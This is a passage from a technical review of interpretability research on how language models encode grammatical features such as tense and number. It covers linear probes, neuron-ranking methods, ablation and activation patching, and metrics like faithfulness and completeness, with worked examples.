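In every model tested on English, linear probes identified inflection with 89% to 99% accuracy at all five depths, but their accuracy on word identity was lower at the last depth than at the first. In the other languages, accuracy on inflection was above 90% at most depths, except in Turkish, where it was between 80% and 90%. Probes with a hidden layer were similarly accurate on inflection but usually less selective, much as in ELMo.

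Li and Subramani describe the selectivity of word identity as close to zero, although in their English tables it is mostly between 10 and 18 points after the first layer. Low selectivity is expected in any case, because identifying a word largely means recognising its form, which the control task also measures.

The inflection task has eight labels, but a probe that could only tell nouns, verbs and adjectives apart, and always chose the most common inflection for each, would be right 73% of the time on the English data. The scores for single labels are therefore more informative than overall accuracy. In GPT-2 small, the linear probes recognised 95.6% of past forms and 97.4% of plurals, averaged over all layers. None of the labels is for participles, so these scores don't show whether a probe can distinguish "she walked" from "she has walked".

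The probes were less accurate on rare categories. In GPT-2 small, accuracy was 96.4% on singular nouns, which had 3,587 test examples, but 84.0% on comparatives (76 examples) and 75.4% on superlatives (52). Third-person verbs such as "walks", which matter most for agreement, had 249 examples and an accuracy of 82.8%. These verbs share their ending with plural nouns, so rarity may not be the only reason for their lower accuracy. The effect of frequency was strongest in Turkish, which Li and Subramani attribute to the language's many rare forms. Probes that memorise words would do worse on rare ones, but so would any classifier with few examples to learn from, so these errors don't show what the probes had learned.

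### How far the controls exclude memorised forms

The score on the control task, which uses random labels, is accuracy minus selectivity. At the start of Pythia-6.9B, the linear probe scored 94.2% on inflection and 92.5% on random labels, so memorising words could account for nearly all of its inflection score. The 92.5% also shows that Li and Subramani did not split their data by word, because no probe could predict random labels for words that were not in its training data.

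By the last layer, accuracy was 95.3% on inflection and 46.9% on the control task, so a word list alone can no longer explain the result. The vector for "walked" now varies with the sentence, which makes the word harder to recognise. Accuracy on inflection hardly changed, so the rise in selectivity from 1.7 to 48.4 does not mean that inflection became easier to read. In ELMo, Hewitt and Liang found that part-of-speech accuracy was slightly higher in the first layer than in the second (97.2% against 96.6%), while selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). A researcher who picks the layer with the highest selectivity may therefore be picking one where words are hard to recognise.

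Checkpoints saved during training give another reason to be cautious about probe accuracy. In Pythia-6.9B, accuracy on inflection was already high at the earliest checkpoints. The first was saved after a single training step, when the weights were still almost random and the model had learned almost nothing about tense, so the probe must have been relying on word forms or their last tokens. Selectivity started low and rose quickly over the next few checkpoints. It therefore helps to separate what the model has learned from what the probe has memorised.

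The Russian results for Qwen2.5-1.5B suggest that selectivity is less useful for detecting when probes rely on surface markers. At the start of that network, the vector for a word reflects little more than the word's last token. Linear probes on these vectors identified only 31.5% of the words but 85.0% of the inflections, with a selectivity of 51.8 points. Russian expresses much of its inflection in word endings, so the probes were probably relying on the endings. A random control can't rule this out, because its labels are unrelated to endings.

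The study's controls therefore rule out a pure word list in the middle and late layers, but not a mixture of memorised forms and endings. Li and Subramani note that they did not separately examine forms with more than one grammatical function. Testing their probes on new verbs, and on forms like "put" in both tenses, would be a much stricter check.

### What a probe can still show

A probe that can read tense at every layer does not locate tense in any particular one. The embedding of a word like "walked" already contains some information about tense, and the residual stream carries it forward, so a probe could score almost perfectly at a layer that does nothing to tense.

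Probing by layer is more informative at a word that doesn't carry the grammatical feature itself. In "While the teacher was talking, the student", a probe can read tense at "student" only after attention has moved that information there, so the first layer where the probe succeeds shows that the information has arrived by that layer. "Sheep" allows a similar test for number, because its embedding is the same in "one sheep" and "these sheep". Both tests need sentences with varied cue words, or the probe may detect only "was" or "these" rather than tense or number.

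Probes can also track what becomes readable during training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) measured selectivity for 12 properties, including part of speech, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. It also measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to changes along the directions the probes found. This sensitivity first peaked before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. For some properties it peaked again after the probe's score had levelled off, so a level score doesn't mean that training has stopped affecting how the model uses a property.

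The weights of a linear probe also define a direction in activation space that researchers can test. Li and Subramani shifted activations from one inflection towards another, and at most layers this changed the linear probe's answer in 98% to 100% of cases. They did not measure whether the model's predictions changed. Researchers can narrow the search from a whole layer to particular neurons by applying a similar classifier to one neuron at a time.

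## Ranking single neurons by how well they track a feature

A probe that reads a whole layer spreads its weights over hundreds of neurons, so its accuracy doesn't show which ones to examine. Researchers therefore score each neuron by how well its activations separate, say, past-tense verbs from present-tense ones, and study those with the highest scores. Different scoring methods measure different properties, so a neuron ranked first by one method may rank far lower by another.

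### Mean differences and one-neuron classifiers

The simplest score is the mean difference:

*s* = neuron's mean activation on past verbs − its mean activation on present verbs

Researchers usually sort by the size of *s* and ignore its sign, because a neuron that switches off for the past is as informative as one that switches on. The method needs only averages, so it is very fast, but a few words can dominate an average. Another option is to choose a threshold for each neuron and classify every verb above it as past. Precision is the share of verbs above the threshold that really are past, and recall is the share of past verbs that the neuron catches. The F1 score combines them:

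F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test list has 100 present-tense verbs and 100 past-tense verbs. Of the past-tense verbs, 30 are "was", 50 end in "-ed" and 20 are irregular forms such as "sang". The table shows how three imaginary neurons would score if each were inactive on all other verbs.

| Neuron | Activation | Mean difference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
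| "was" detector | 5 on "was" | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| "-ed" detector | 2 on "-ed" forms | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Past-tense detector | 0.8 on all past verbs | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two scores rank the neurons in opposite orders. F1 ranks the right one first here, but only because the list includes irregular past verbs. If they were all regular, the "-ed" detector would also have an F1 of 1. Adding 50 participles, as in "has walked", to the non-past examples would halve the detector's precision.

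Both scores would miss a neuron whose activations are medium on past verbs and either very low or very high on present verbs. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label, would find it.

High scores in Pythia's first layer need particular caution. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) points out that the first MLP runs alongside attention, so it receives only the embedding of the current token. A first-layer neuron therefore has the same activation on "put" in "She put" and "She can put". It can respond to a list of past forms, but its activation can't depend on which tense a syncretic form has in its sentence. GPT-2's first MLP runs after attention and doesn't have this limit.

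### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

Some of the early work on grammatical neurons used translation systems. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, trained 18 LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and three only reproduced the English. The researchers expected that if separately trained networks all developed a similar neuron, that neuron was probably important. Their main score was

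MaxCorr = the largest |ρ| between this neuron and any neuron in any other network

where ρ is the correlation between two neurons' activations on the same words. A stricter version finds the best match in each of the other networks and keeps the weakest of these.

Correlation needs no grammatical labels, so it can find neurons that track features nobody thought to test for. One neuron was strongly active on numbers at the start of a sentence, as in a numbered list, but not on numbers elsewhere. But a neuron can score highly by tracking anything the networks have in common. In an English–Spanish network, the word's position in the sentence accounted for 92% of the variance in the top neuron's activations. To find tense neurons, Bau and colleagues had to label the verbs and fit a small classifier to each neuron.

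One of the best tense neurons, in an English–Arabic network, had an F1 of 0.56. It tended to be positive on present verbs such as "recognizes" and "recalls", and negative on past ones such as "disbursed". The network read words letter by letter, so it could easily have learned to detect "-ed", but the neuron was also negative on the irregular "held". It was weakly positive on the nouns "videos" and "punishments", probably because they end in "-s" like "recalls". The neuron seems to have depended only partly on word endings.

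However, several of the published examples are not tensed verbs. "Published" (after "has") and "held" (in "discussion held on 21 October") are participles, and "commemorate" is an infinitive after "to". A neuron that separates past forms and participles from other verb forms would respond the same way, so these examples don't show that the neuron tracks tense.

Similar neurons appeared in other networks. The best match in a French network had a correlation of −0.69 (the sign of a neuron is arbitrary), while in the networks that only copied English no match was stronger than −0.33. This suggests that translation encouraged the networks to represent tense in a way that copying did not. Changing one neuron in an English–Spanish network turned past verbs into present ones in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. For number, the best result was 37%, from changing five neurons, and the researchers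 suspect that number is spread across more neurons.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* applied the correlation method to five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron, it found the best match in each of the other copies over 100 million tokens of text. With tens of thousands of neurons to choose from, some matches will be good by chance. The study therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, and subtracted the result:

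excess correlation = mean best match − mean best match after mixing

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 4.16% of neurons in GPT-2 small (about 1,500) and 1.26% in Pythia-160M passed. Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that respond to something specific. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that they appear early in training and that more than 80% are still universal at later stages.

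Most neurons thus have no close counterpart in another copy of the same model. A tense neuron found in one copy of GPT-2 small may not exist in the next, so researchers should repeat the search in several copies before making claims about the architecture. But the correlations cover all kinds of text, so two neurons with a low correlation could still respond similarly to verbs and share a role in tense.

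### Weights of a regularised probe

Instead of scoring neurons separately, researchers can train one linear probe on all of them and rank them by the size of their weights. The probe can then give weight to a neuron that is useful only in combination with others. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained their probes to minimise

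−Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|*w*| + λ₂ Σ*w*²

The first term penalises wrong answers. The other two penalise large weights, but they affect duplicate neurons differently. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and the probe needs a total weight of 2 from them. The λ₁ term is the same however they divide that weight, so training may put it all on one neuron, and the other then disappears from the ranking despite being just as informative. The λ₂ term is lowest when each has a weight of 1, but both may then rank below a less informative neuron with a weight of 1.5. The ranking also depends on the scale of the activations unless the researcher rescales them first, because a neuron whose activations are ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight.

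Durrani and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of a layer's output, so their counts don't refer to MLP neurons. They joined the outputs of all 13 layers of BERT (counting the embeddings) into one vector of 9,984 neurons and tested how few of the top-ranked neurons a retrained probe needed. With 400, or 4%, the probe identified parts of speech with 95.86% accuracy, compared with 96.04% with all 9,984. XLNet, a model of the same size, also needed about 400. They describe this task as morphology, and some of its labels mark number, such as the one for plural proper nouns. But the accuracy covers every part of speech, so 400 is not an estimate of how many neurons carry tense or plural.

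The top-ranked neurons for this task came from every layer in BERT and mostly from the lower layers in XLNet. One probe took all the layers as input, so the weight it gave a neuron in one layer depended on the neurons in the others. But neighbouring layers contain near-duplicate neurons, and the penalties partly determine which copy gets the weight, so the number of top-ranked neurons in each layer doesn't show which layer computes the information.

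Mikhailov, Serikov and Artemova (2021), in *Morph Call*, used the same ranking method on four multilingual models and tested number, person, case and gender separately. Person and case needed more neurons than number and gender. In another task, the probe had to detect sentences where the subject had the wrong number, such as "The girls has". The relevant neurons for this task were spread across all layers for English, but were generally in the middle and higher layers for Russian, German and French. Simple classifiers based on pieces of words did well at detecting whether a word carried a grammatical feature at all, so a neuron could rank highly on that task by responding to word form. The study did not test tense.

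### Sparse probes limited to *k* neurons

A *k*-sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses at most *k* neurons. With *k* = 1, it is the one-neuron classifier. With larger values of *k*, the probe can find small groups of neurons, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. A layer of Pythia-70M has about 2.1 million pairs of neurons and 1.4 billion groups of three.

Researchers therefore need shortcuts. One is to take the *k* neurons with the best individual scores. Another is to train a probe on many neurons, keep those with the largest weights, retrain, and repeat until *k* are left. Gurnee and colleagues also used an algorithm that can prove no other group of *k* neurons would do better on the training data, but it often ran out of time.

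Gurnee and colleagues tested these methods on seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using more than 100 properties of text, including past tense and plural number. For tense, they compared past-tense verbs only with other verbs, so that a neuron couldn't score well just by responding to verbs in general. The table gives the F1 on new text in the best layer, averaged over all models and properties.

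| Method of choosing neurons | One neuron | Eight neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weights of a regularised probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probe | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The mean difference did as well as any other method for a single neuron and was more than 100 times faster than two of them. Probe weights were slightly better for groups of eight, presumably because they account for how neurons work together. The comparison favours the mean difference, though, because the researchers saved time by first keeping only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences in each layer, and only 50 for the optimal probe. A neuron with a small mean difference but high mutual information might never have been considered. The averages are also weak evidence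 about tense or plural in particular.

A sparse probe is meant to find the smallest useful group of neurons, so it tends to leave out duplicates. If two neurons track the plural equally well, the probe may select only one. Researchers can find the other by removing the first and running the search again.

Probes that used a whole layer recognised specific prefixes and suffixes fairly well, but sparse probes unexpectedly did not. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model does not need a dedicated neuron for a suffix because the token's embedding already identifies it. If they are right, neurons that detect only the spelling "-ed" may be rare. But the embedding of "walked" also identifies it as a past form, so the same argument would make dedicated neurons for regular past verbs less likely. The argument is weaker for "put", because the model has to work out its tense from context.

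### Good probes and good rankings

To check a ranking, researchers often retrain a probe on the top *k* neurons and report its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that high accuracy may mean either that the ranking found informative neurons or that the probe can do well with almost any neurons.

They separated the two by combining each ranking with different probes. Their data covered 13 grammatical attributes in nine languages, with activations from three layers of multilingual BERT, giving 156 combinations. One probe was linear, and the other, a Gaussian probe, modeled each neuron's values as a bell curve for each label. Each probe produced its own ranking, and mean differences gave a third. They also tested each ranking in reverse order and added a random one.

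In almost half of the combinations, top-ranked neurons gave better accuracy than random ones, and random ones gave better accuracy than bottom-ranked ones, as one would hope. The other combinations showed why the usual check is unreliable. In some, the Gaussian probe did better with random neurons, or even with the ranking reversed, than the linear probe did with its own top neurons. The Gaussian probe's selectivity was lower, which suggests that it was memorising words. In others, the Gaussian probe failed because the activations didn't follow bell curves, and the linear probe did better even with a bad ranking.

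Comparing rankings with the same probe is fairer. In that comparison, the Gaussian ranking was best for small groups of neurons and the linear ranking was best for large ones, while the mean-difference ranking usually came third. Even the linear probe was more accurate with a few neurons from the Gaussian ranking than with the same number from the linear ranking.

The order of the ranking methods changed when Antverg and Belinkov tested whether the model used the neurons. They shifted the top-ranked neurons towards their average values for another tense, number or gender, and counted how often the model output the same word in a different form, such as "made" instead of "makes". Ranking by mean difference now worked best in most cases. For English tense in the last layer, the success rate levelled off at 46% with 30 neurons from the mean-difference ranking, 51% with 60 from the linear ranking,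 and 41% with 120 from the Gaussian ranking.

This test is also biased toward the mean-difference ranking. The size of each shift depended on the difference between the neuron's two averages, and the ranking sorts by that same difference. Its top 30 neurons therefore received larger shifts than any other 30 would have, which may explain part of its advantage. Even so, the contrast with the probe results shows that the neurons that best predict tense in a probe need not be the ones that affect the output most.

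### Information in negative values

Rankings usually use activations after the nonlinear function *g*, because the next matrix multiplies those values. In GPT-2 and Pythia, *g* is GELU, which multiplies its input *z* by the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. It brings strongly negative inputs close to zero, so −3 becomes about −0.004, but a mildly negative input such as −0.75 becomes −0.17. A neuron can therefore distinguish two words even if its activation is negative for both.

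*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that some neurons do this with function words. The paper ranked neurons without labels, by how far the distribution of their inputs to *g* departs from a bell curve. One high-ranking neuron in Pythia-1.4B separates similar vectors for words such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten pairs it separated most, both inputs to *g* were negative.

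They then set the negative inputs of the top 1% of neurons in each layer to zero in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. Accuracy on grammatical minimal pairs fell sharply. As a control, they did the same to the lowest-ranked neurons until the model was equally poor at predicting text in general. This took between 20% and 50% of the neurons, depending on the model, but left grammar largely intact. In Llama, damage in the early layers especially hurt subject–verb agreement, and predictions of auxiliaries suffered more than those of nouns and main verbs.

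Kong and colleagues did not look for neurons specific to tense or number, and their ranking wouldn't identify them. But auxiliaries mark both tense and number, so the finding matters to anyone looking for such neurons. A search for words that strongly activate a neuron would miss differences between negative values, and the mean difference after GELU would be at most about 0.17. Ranking neurons again by their values before GELU would help. The effect may be weaker in Pythia-70M, since the values of the most unusual neurons depart further from a bell curve in larger Pythia models.

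### Why top-activating examples cannot settle a label

Public catalogues label neurons, like SAE features, based on the passages with the highest activations. Suppose a neuron in GPT-2 small could be labelled either "plural" or "-s and -es endings". Both labels fit a list of examples with "dogs", "boxes" and "houses", but the activations on "children" and "runs" would show which is better. If the neuron's activation is 6 on "dogs", 3 on "children" and 0 on "runs", "plural" is the better label. If it is 0 on "children" and 3 on "runs", the label should mention the ending. But neither word would appear among the top 20 examples, because thousands of regular plurals would rank higher.

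The list of a neuron's top examples also depends on the amount of text searched. Gurnee and colleagues studied a neuron in Pythia-70M that activates on "factors" in "prime factors" and on many unrelated phrases. When they searched 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". A label based on those 20 examples would miss nearly everything else the neuron responds to.

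A high F1 doesn't guarantee a good label either. Another neuron recognised the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but fewer than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen counterexamples to lower the score. Similarly, a "past tense" neuron could have a high F1 and still respond to participles if the test set contained few of them.

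Averaging a neuron's activation on each token in the vocabulary shows more fully what the neuron responds to. These averages showed that neurons that seemed to respond to the names of athletes in particular sports responded to words about those sports in general, and that the ice hockey neuron appeared to be a Canada neuron. For grammar, researchers need a separate average for each use of a token, because a single average would merge "put" as a present form with "put" as a past form.

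A neuron found this way may still not match any standard grammatical category. In Pythia-6.9B, a neuron that came up in the search for passive verbs was active on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on participles that modify nouns, so its recall for passives was high but its precision was low. Another neuron was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives or some past participles.

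All these labels describe the words on which a neuron is active, so they suit input-side neurons. An output-side neuron that promotes "asked" might be most active on nouns. To find such neurons, researchers can label each token with the tense of the next word and rank neurons by how well they predict it. Gurnee and colleagues proposed this kind of search but did not try it. They did compare neurons' output weights with the unembedding vectors, and found that neurons active at the end of a sentence raise the scores of most capitalised words and lower those of most lowercase ones. The same calculation with "asked" and "asks" would show which form a candidate neuron directly favours.

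## Testing by intervention whether the model uses the neurons

A neuron that separates past from present verbs perfectly may still have no effect on the model's prediction of the next word. To test this, researchers change the neuron's activation while the model processes a sentence, let the later layers run as usual, and check whether the model now assigns a higher probability to a different verb form.

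### Ablation and activation patching

To ablate a neuron, a researcher overwrites its activation with a value that carries no information about the current sentence. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 after plural subjects and 0.4 after singular ones, and the test set has equal numbers of each. After "The teachers", the 2.0 has three common replacements:

| Method | New activation | Source of the value |
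|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | the same for every neuron |
| Mean ablation | 1.2 | the neuron's average over the test set |
| Resample ablation | 0.4 or 2.0 | the neuron's activation on another sentence, chosen at random |

Zero ablation is the simplest, but in this example it gives the neuron a value it never has on the test sentences. Arora and colleagues warn that such activations may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. If the model then picks the wrong verb, the cause may be the unusual input rather than the loss of information about number. Mean ablation keeps the neuron's usual contribution and removes only what varies from sentence to sentence, though the result depends on which sentences go into the average. For example, the mean could be close to zero over ordinary text, where the neuron might be inactive most of the time. Resample ablation always uses a value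 the neuron actually takes, but researchers have to average the results over many random choices.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in models such as Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B and found only a modest difference between zero and mean ablation. For neurons chosen by one attribution method, the average necessity score was 0.49 with either kind of ablation, and for another method it was 0.45 with mean ablation and 0.50 with zero ablation. Mean ablation did somewhat more specific damage, with specificity gaps of 36.1 and 30.7 percentage points for the two methods, compared with 29.4 and 26.8 for zero ablation.

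Activation patching copies a neuron's activation from one run of the model into another. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, treats all three kinds of ablation as forms of patching. Patching is most informative between the two sentences of a minimal pair, which here differ only in number. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the effect as

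patching effect = *m*(*x*, with *a* replaced by *a*′) − *m*(*x*)

For example, *x* could be "The teacher", *a* the neuron's activation on it, and *a*′ its activation on "The teachers". The metric *m* is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". Suppose *m* is −3.0 after "The teacher" and 3.0 after "The teachers", a difference of 6.0. If patching one neuron raises *m* from −3.0 to −2.4, its effect is 0.6, or a tenth of the full difference. The effects of all the neurons need not add up to 6.0, because patching an earlier neuron can also change a later one, so the same effect may be counted twice.

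### Attribution as a cheap estimate

Measuring every effect this way requires a separate run for each neuron. For the 12,288 neurons of Pythia-70M and 300 sentence pairs, that is almost 3.7 million runs for a single token position. Attribution patching estimates the effects instead:

estimated effect = ∂*m*/∂*a* × (*a*′ − *a*)

The gradient ∂*m*/∂*a* is the rate at which the metric changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. If it is 0.5 and patching would raise the activation from 0.4 to 1.6, the estimated effect is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. Estimating the effect of every neuron in the model takes one run on each sentence and one backward pass to compute the gradients.

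The estimate assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate, which can be badly wrong. Suppose *m* rises one-for-one with *a* until *a* reaches 1 and then stays flat. Patching the neuron from 3 to 0 lowers *m* by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. Integrated gradients, which takes more computation, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. With ten points at 0, 0.3, 0.6, ..., 2.7, the gradient is 1 at four of them and 0 at the rest. The average is 0.4, so the estimate is 0.4 × (0 − 3) = −1.2, much closer to the true effect of −1.

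Marks and colleagues use ten points in this way because the simple estimate is too low in parts of Pythia-70M's early layers. Arora and colleagues get good results from RelP, a relevance-based method that needs only one backward pass. Both groups use attribution only to choose candidates, which they then test with real ablations.

### Early causal work on grammatical number

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, patched single neurons in five sizes of GPT-2 and two other models. They wrote 300 prompts for each of several sentence structures and swapped the subject for its other form, such as "author" for "authors". Their measure was the ratio *y* of the probability of the originally wrong verb form to that of the originally correct one:

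total effect = *y* after the swap ÷ *y* before the swap − 1

If *y* rises from 0.02 to 50, the total effect is 2,499, while the logit difference changes by ln 2,500, or about 7.8. A few prompts with huge ratios can dominate an average of total effects, which is a reason to prefer logit differences.

When the verb came directly after the subject, total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000. They were larger when an adverb separated the two, as in "The kids gently", and smaller when a phrase containing another noun did. In models with random weights they were close to zero, so the preference for the correct form came from training. GPT-2 also favoured the correct form more strongly after plural subjects than after singular ones, perhaps because it treats the plural verb, which has no ending, as the default.

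Finlayson and colleagues measured each neuron's share of the swap's effect by leaving the prompt unchanged and giving that neuron the value it would have had after the swap. They count 768 neurons per layer in GPT-2 small, the width of the residual stream, so these are not the 3,072 MLP neurons. Among the top 5% of neurons in each layer, effects grew steadily towards the last layers when the verb directly followed the subject. When other words came between them, effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero.

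They suggest that GPT-2 has two agreement mechanisms. Part of the contrast could have a simpler cause if the patched neurons were at the subject's token. In "The athlete", that token is also the last one, so its stream leads directly to the output. In "The mother behind the cars", attention has to move information about the subject's number out of its stream before the last layer, and later changes to that stream cannot affect the verb. In layer 21 of GPT-2 medium, structures that linguists would call similar tended to share more of their top neurons, which is further evidence about shared processing. In larger models, the effects had lower peaks and were spread over more layers, so the relevant neurons may be easier to find in small models.

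Lasri and colleagues removed number from whole layers of BERT instead of patching single neurons. They trained a linear probe for number and deleted the direction θ that it had found from each activation vector *r*:

*r*′ = *r* − (θ · *r* / |θ|²) θ

They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the procedure until no linear probe could recover number. BERT made more agreement errors as a result, so it had been using this information. Erasing number at the noun hurt agreement only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the verb's position hurt agreement only after layer 9.

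Deleting many directions could damage BERT in ways unrelated to number, but the study has a good check for this. Directions learned from verbs did no harm when deleted at the noun, and directions learned from nouns had little effect when deleted at the verb. The damage was therefore specific, and BERT must represent number differently on nouns and verbs. A learned intervention can also overfit its training sentences, as *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) points out, so it needs testing on other kinds of sentences.

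In their attention experiments, stopping the verb's position from attending to the noun in any one layer had almost no effect. Doing so over a range of layers lowered accuracy by about 10%, and stopping all tokens from attending to the noun lowered it by up to 40%. A researcher who tested only one layer at a time could have wrongly concluded that attention to the noun was unimportant.

### The subject–verb agreement benchmark

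Marks and colleagues adapted Finlayson's sentences into a benchmark with four sentence types. Arora and colleagues, among others, have since used the benchmark. Each prompt has a counterpart that differs only in whether the verb's subject is singular or plural.

| Sentence type | Prompt and next verb | Partner and next verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents (are) | The parent (is) |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers (like) | The athlete that the manager (likes) |
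| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like (does) | The athletes that the managers like (do) |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars (have) | The secretary near the cars (has) |

Arora and colleagues choose neurons using 300 pairs of each type and test them on 40 others. A model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the simple and within-clause sentences right. It would fail on the other two types because the nearest noun, "managers" or "cars", stays the same when the subject changes, so the model would choose the same verb form for both prompts.

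The benchmark covers number but not tense. All the subjects in the table form their plural with "-s", so these examples cannot distinguish a neuron that tracks plural number from one that tracks the ending.

### Faithfulness and completeness

The effects of single neurons don't show whether a group of them is enough to produce the behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, usually with mean ablation, and compare the result with the full model:

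faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing))

Each *m* is an average logit difference, and *m*(nothing) is its value when everything is ablated. Suppose the full model scores 3.0, the fully ablated model −1.0 and the circuit 2.2. Faithfulness is then

(2.2 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.8

Subtracting the ablated score matters because a model that knows nothing about the particular sentence may still prefer one verb form.

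Completeness uses the same formula, but the researcher ablates the circuit and keeps everything else:

completeness = (*m*(everything outside the circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing))

Despite its name, completeness is ideally 0, meaning that the rest of the model cannot do the task. If the rest scores 0.2 in the same example, completeness is 1.2 / 4.0 = 0.3, so the neurons outside the circuit can still produce 30% of the effect by themselves.

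Researchers should report faithfulness separately for singular and plural subjects, because a good average can hide serious failure on one of them. If the circuit above scored 5.4 after every singular subject and −1.0 after every plural one, it would get every plural wrong, but its average would still be 2.2 and its faithfulness 0.8. The score also depends on which layers it covers. Marks and colleagues measure faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because components in the earliest layers tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences may contain different words from those used to find the circuit.

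### Necessity, sufficiency and selectivity of effect

A group of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour breaks down without it, and sufficient if restoring the group alone brings the behaviour back. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows that the two can differ, using a small circuit that recognises "Nobel Peace". An attention head carries "Nobel" forward, and a neuron in the next layer responds when it receives both words. Disrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the circuit, so all of them are necessary. But when the input is a different phrase, copying in the neuron's activation restores the behaviour, while copying in the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing.

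The opposite can happen with backups. If either of two neurons is enough to produce a plural verb, ablating only one changes nothing. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore objects to calling a set of components "the" mechanism because patching it changed the output, since other components might have the same effect. It recommends testing in both directions.

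Researchers can test every combination of neurons in a small group. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) did this for nine neurons linked to the plural "-s" and another nine linked to the choice between "there is" and "there are". Each group has 512 subsets. For each subset, the study turned off the rest of the group and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original. It used prompts on which the whole group had already proved necessary and sufficient, so the results show which neurons in the group matter on those prompts but not how often the group is needed.

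An ablation is selective if it affects the grammatical feature under study and little else. (Selectivity has a different meaning for probes.) A group of neurons could be necessary for the past tense simply because the model can't write sensible English without them.

Tests of necessity and sufficiency both need a comparison with an equal number of random neurons from the same layers. The researcher ablates these random neurons in the necessity test and patches them in the sufficiency test. This control is rather weak because most neurons have little influence on any given word, so almost any influential group would have a larger effect than a random one.

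As a stricter control, Kong and colleagues ablated other neurons until the model predicted ordinary text as badly as it did without the chosen ones. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) measures this kind of damage by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, and compares chosen and random neurons on the same 100 examples.

A related control pushes the model's activations by the same amount in a random direction. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), pushing a Qwen model's activations along a "language direction" made 99.4% of the characters in its output Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same size. But pushes of the same size can damage the model by different amounts, so this control can't replace measuring how well the model still works.

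The most direct test of selectivity uses sentences that the ablation should leave unaffected. If a group of neurons is specific to the past tense, ablating it should make "asked" less likely after "While the teacher was talking, the student", but the model should still choose "are" after "The dogs in the park".

### Three ablation studies

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, report the largest effect. They looked for neurons in Llama-3-8B that help determine whether the next word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They used unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus, keeping only those that GPT-4o-mini continued with the same part of speech as the original in all ten completions. Using integrated gradients, they found the neurons in each layer that most often had a strong influence on one of the four categories. They then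 dropped those whose counts across the categories could be due to chance, which left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total.

Disabling all of these neurons changed the part of speech of the predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random neurons in each layer.

| Original next word | Chosen neurons disabled | Random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
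| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

This is strong evidence that the neurons influence the next word, but weaker evidence that they are specific to grammar. The researchers chose them for their influence, so a large gap from random neurons is unsurprising. They also disabled the neurons for all four categories together, so we can't tell from the result whether the "verb" neurons matter more for verbs than for nouns. A harder control would have been to disable influential neurons that the chance test had rejected, such as the 105 of 202 it rejected in the last layer.

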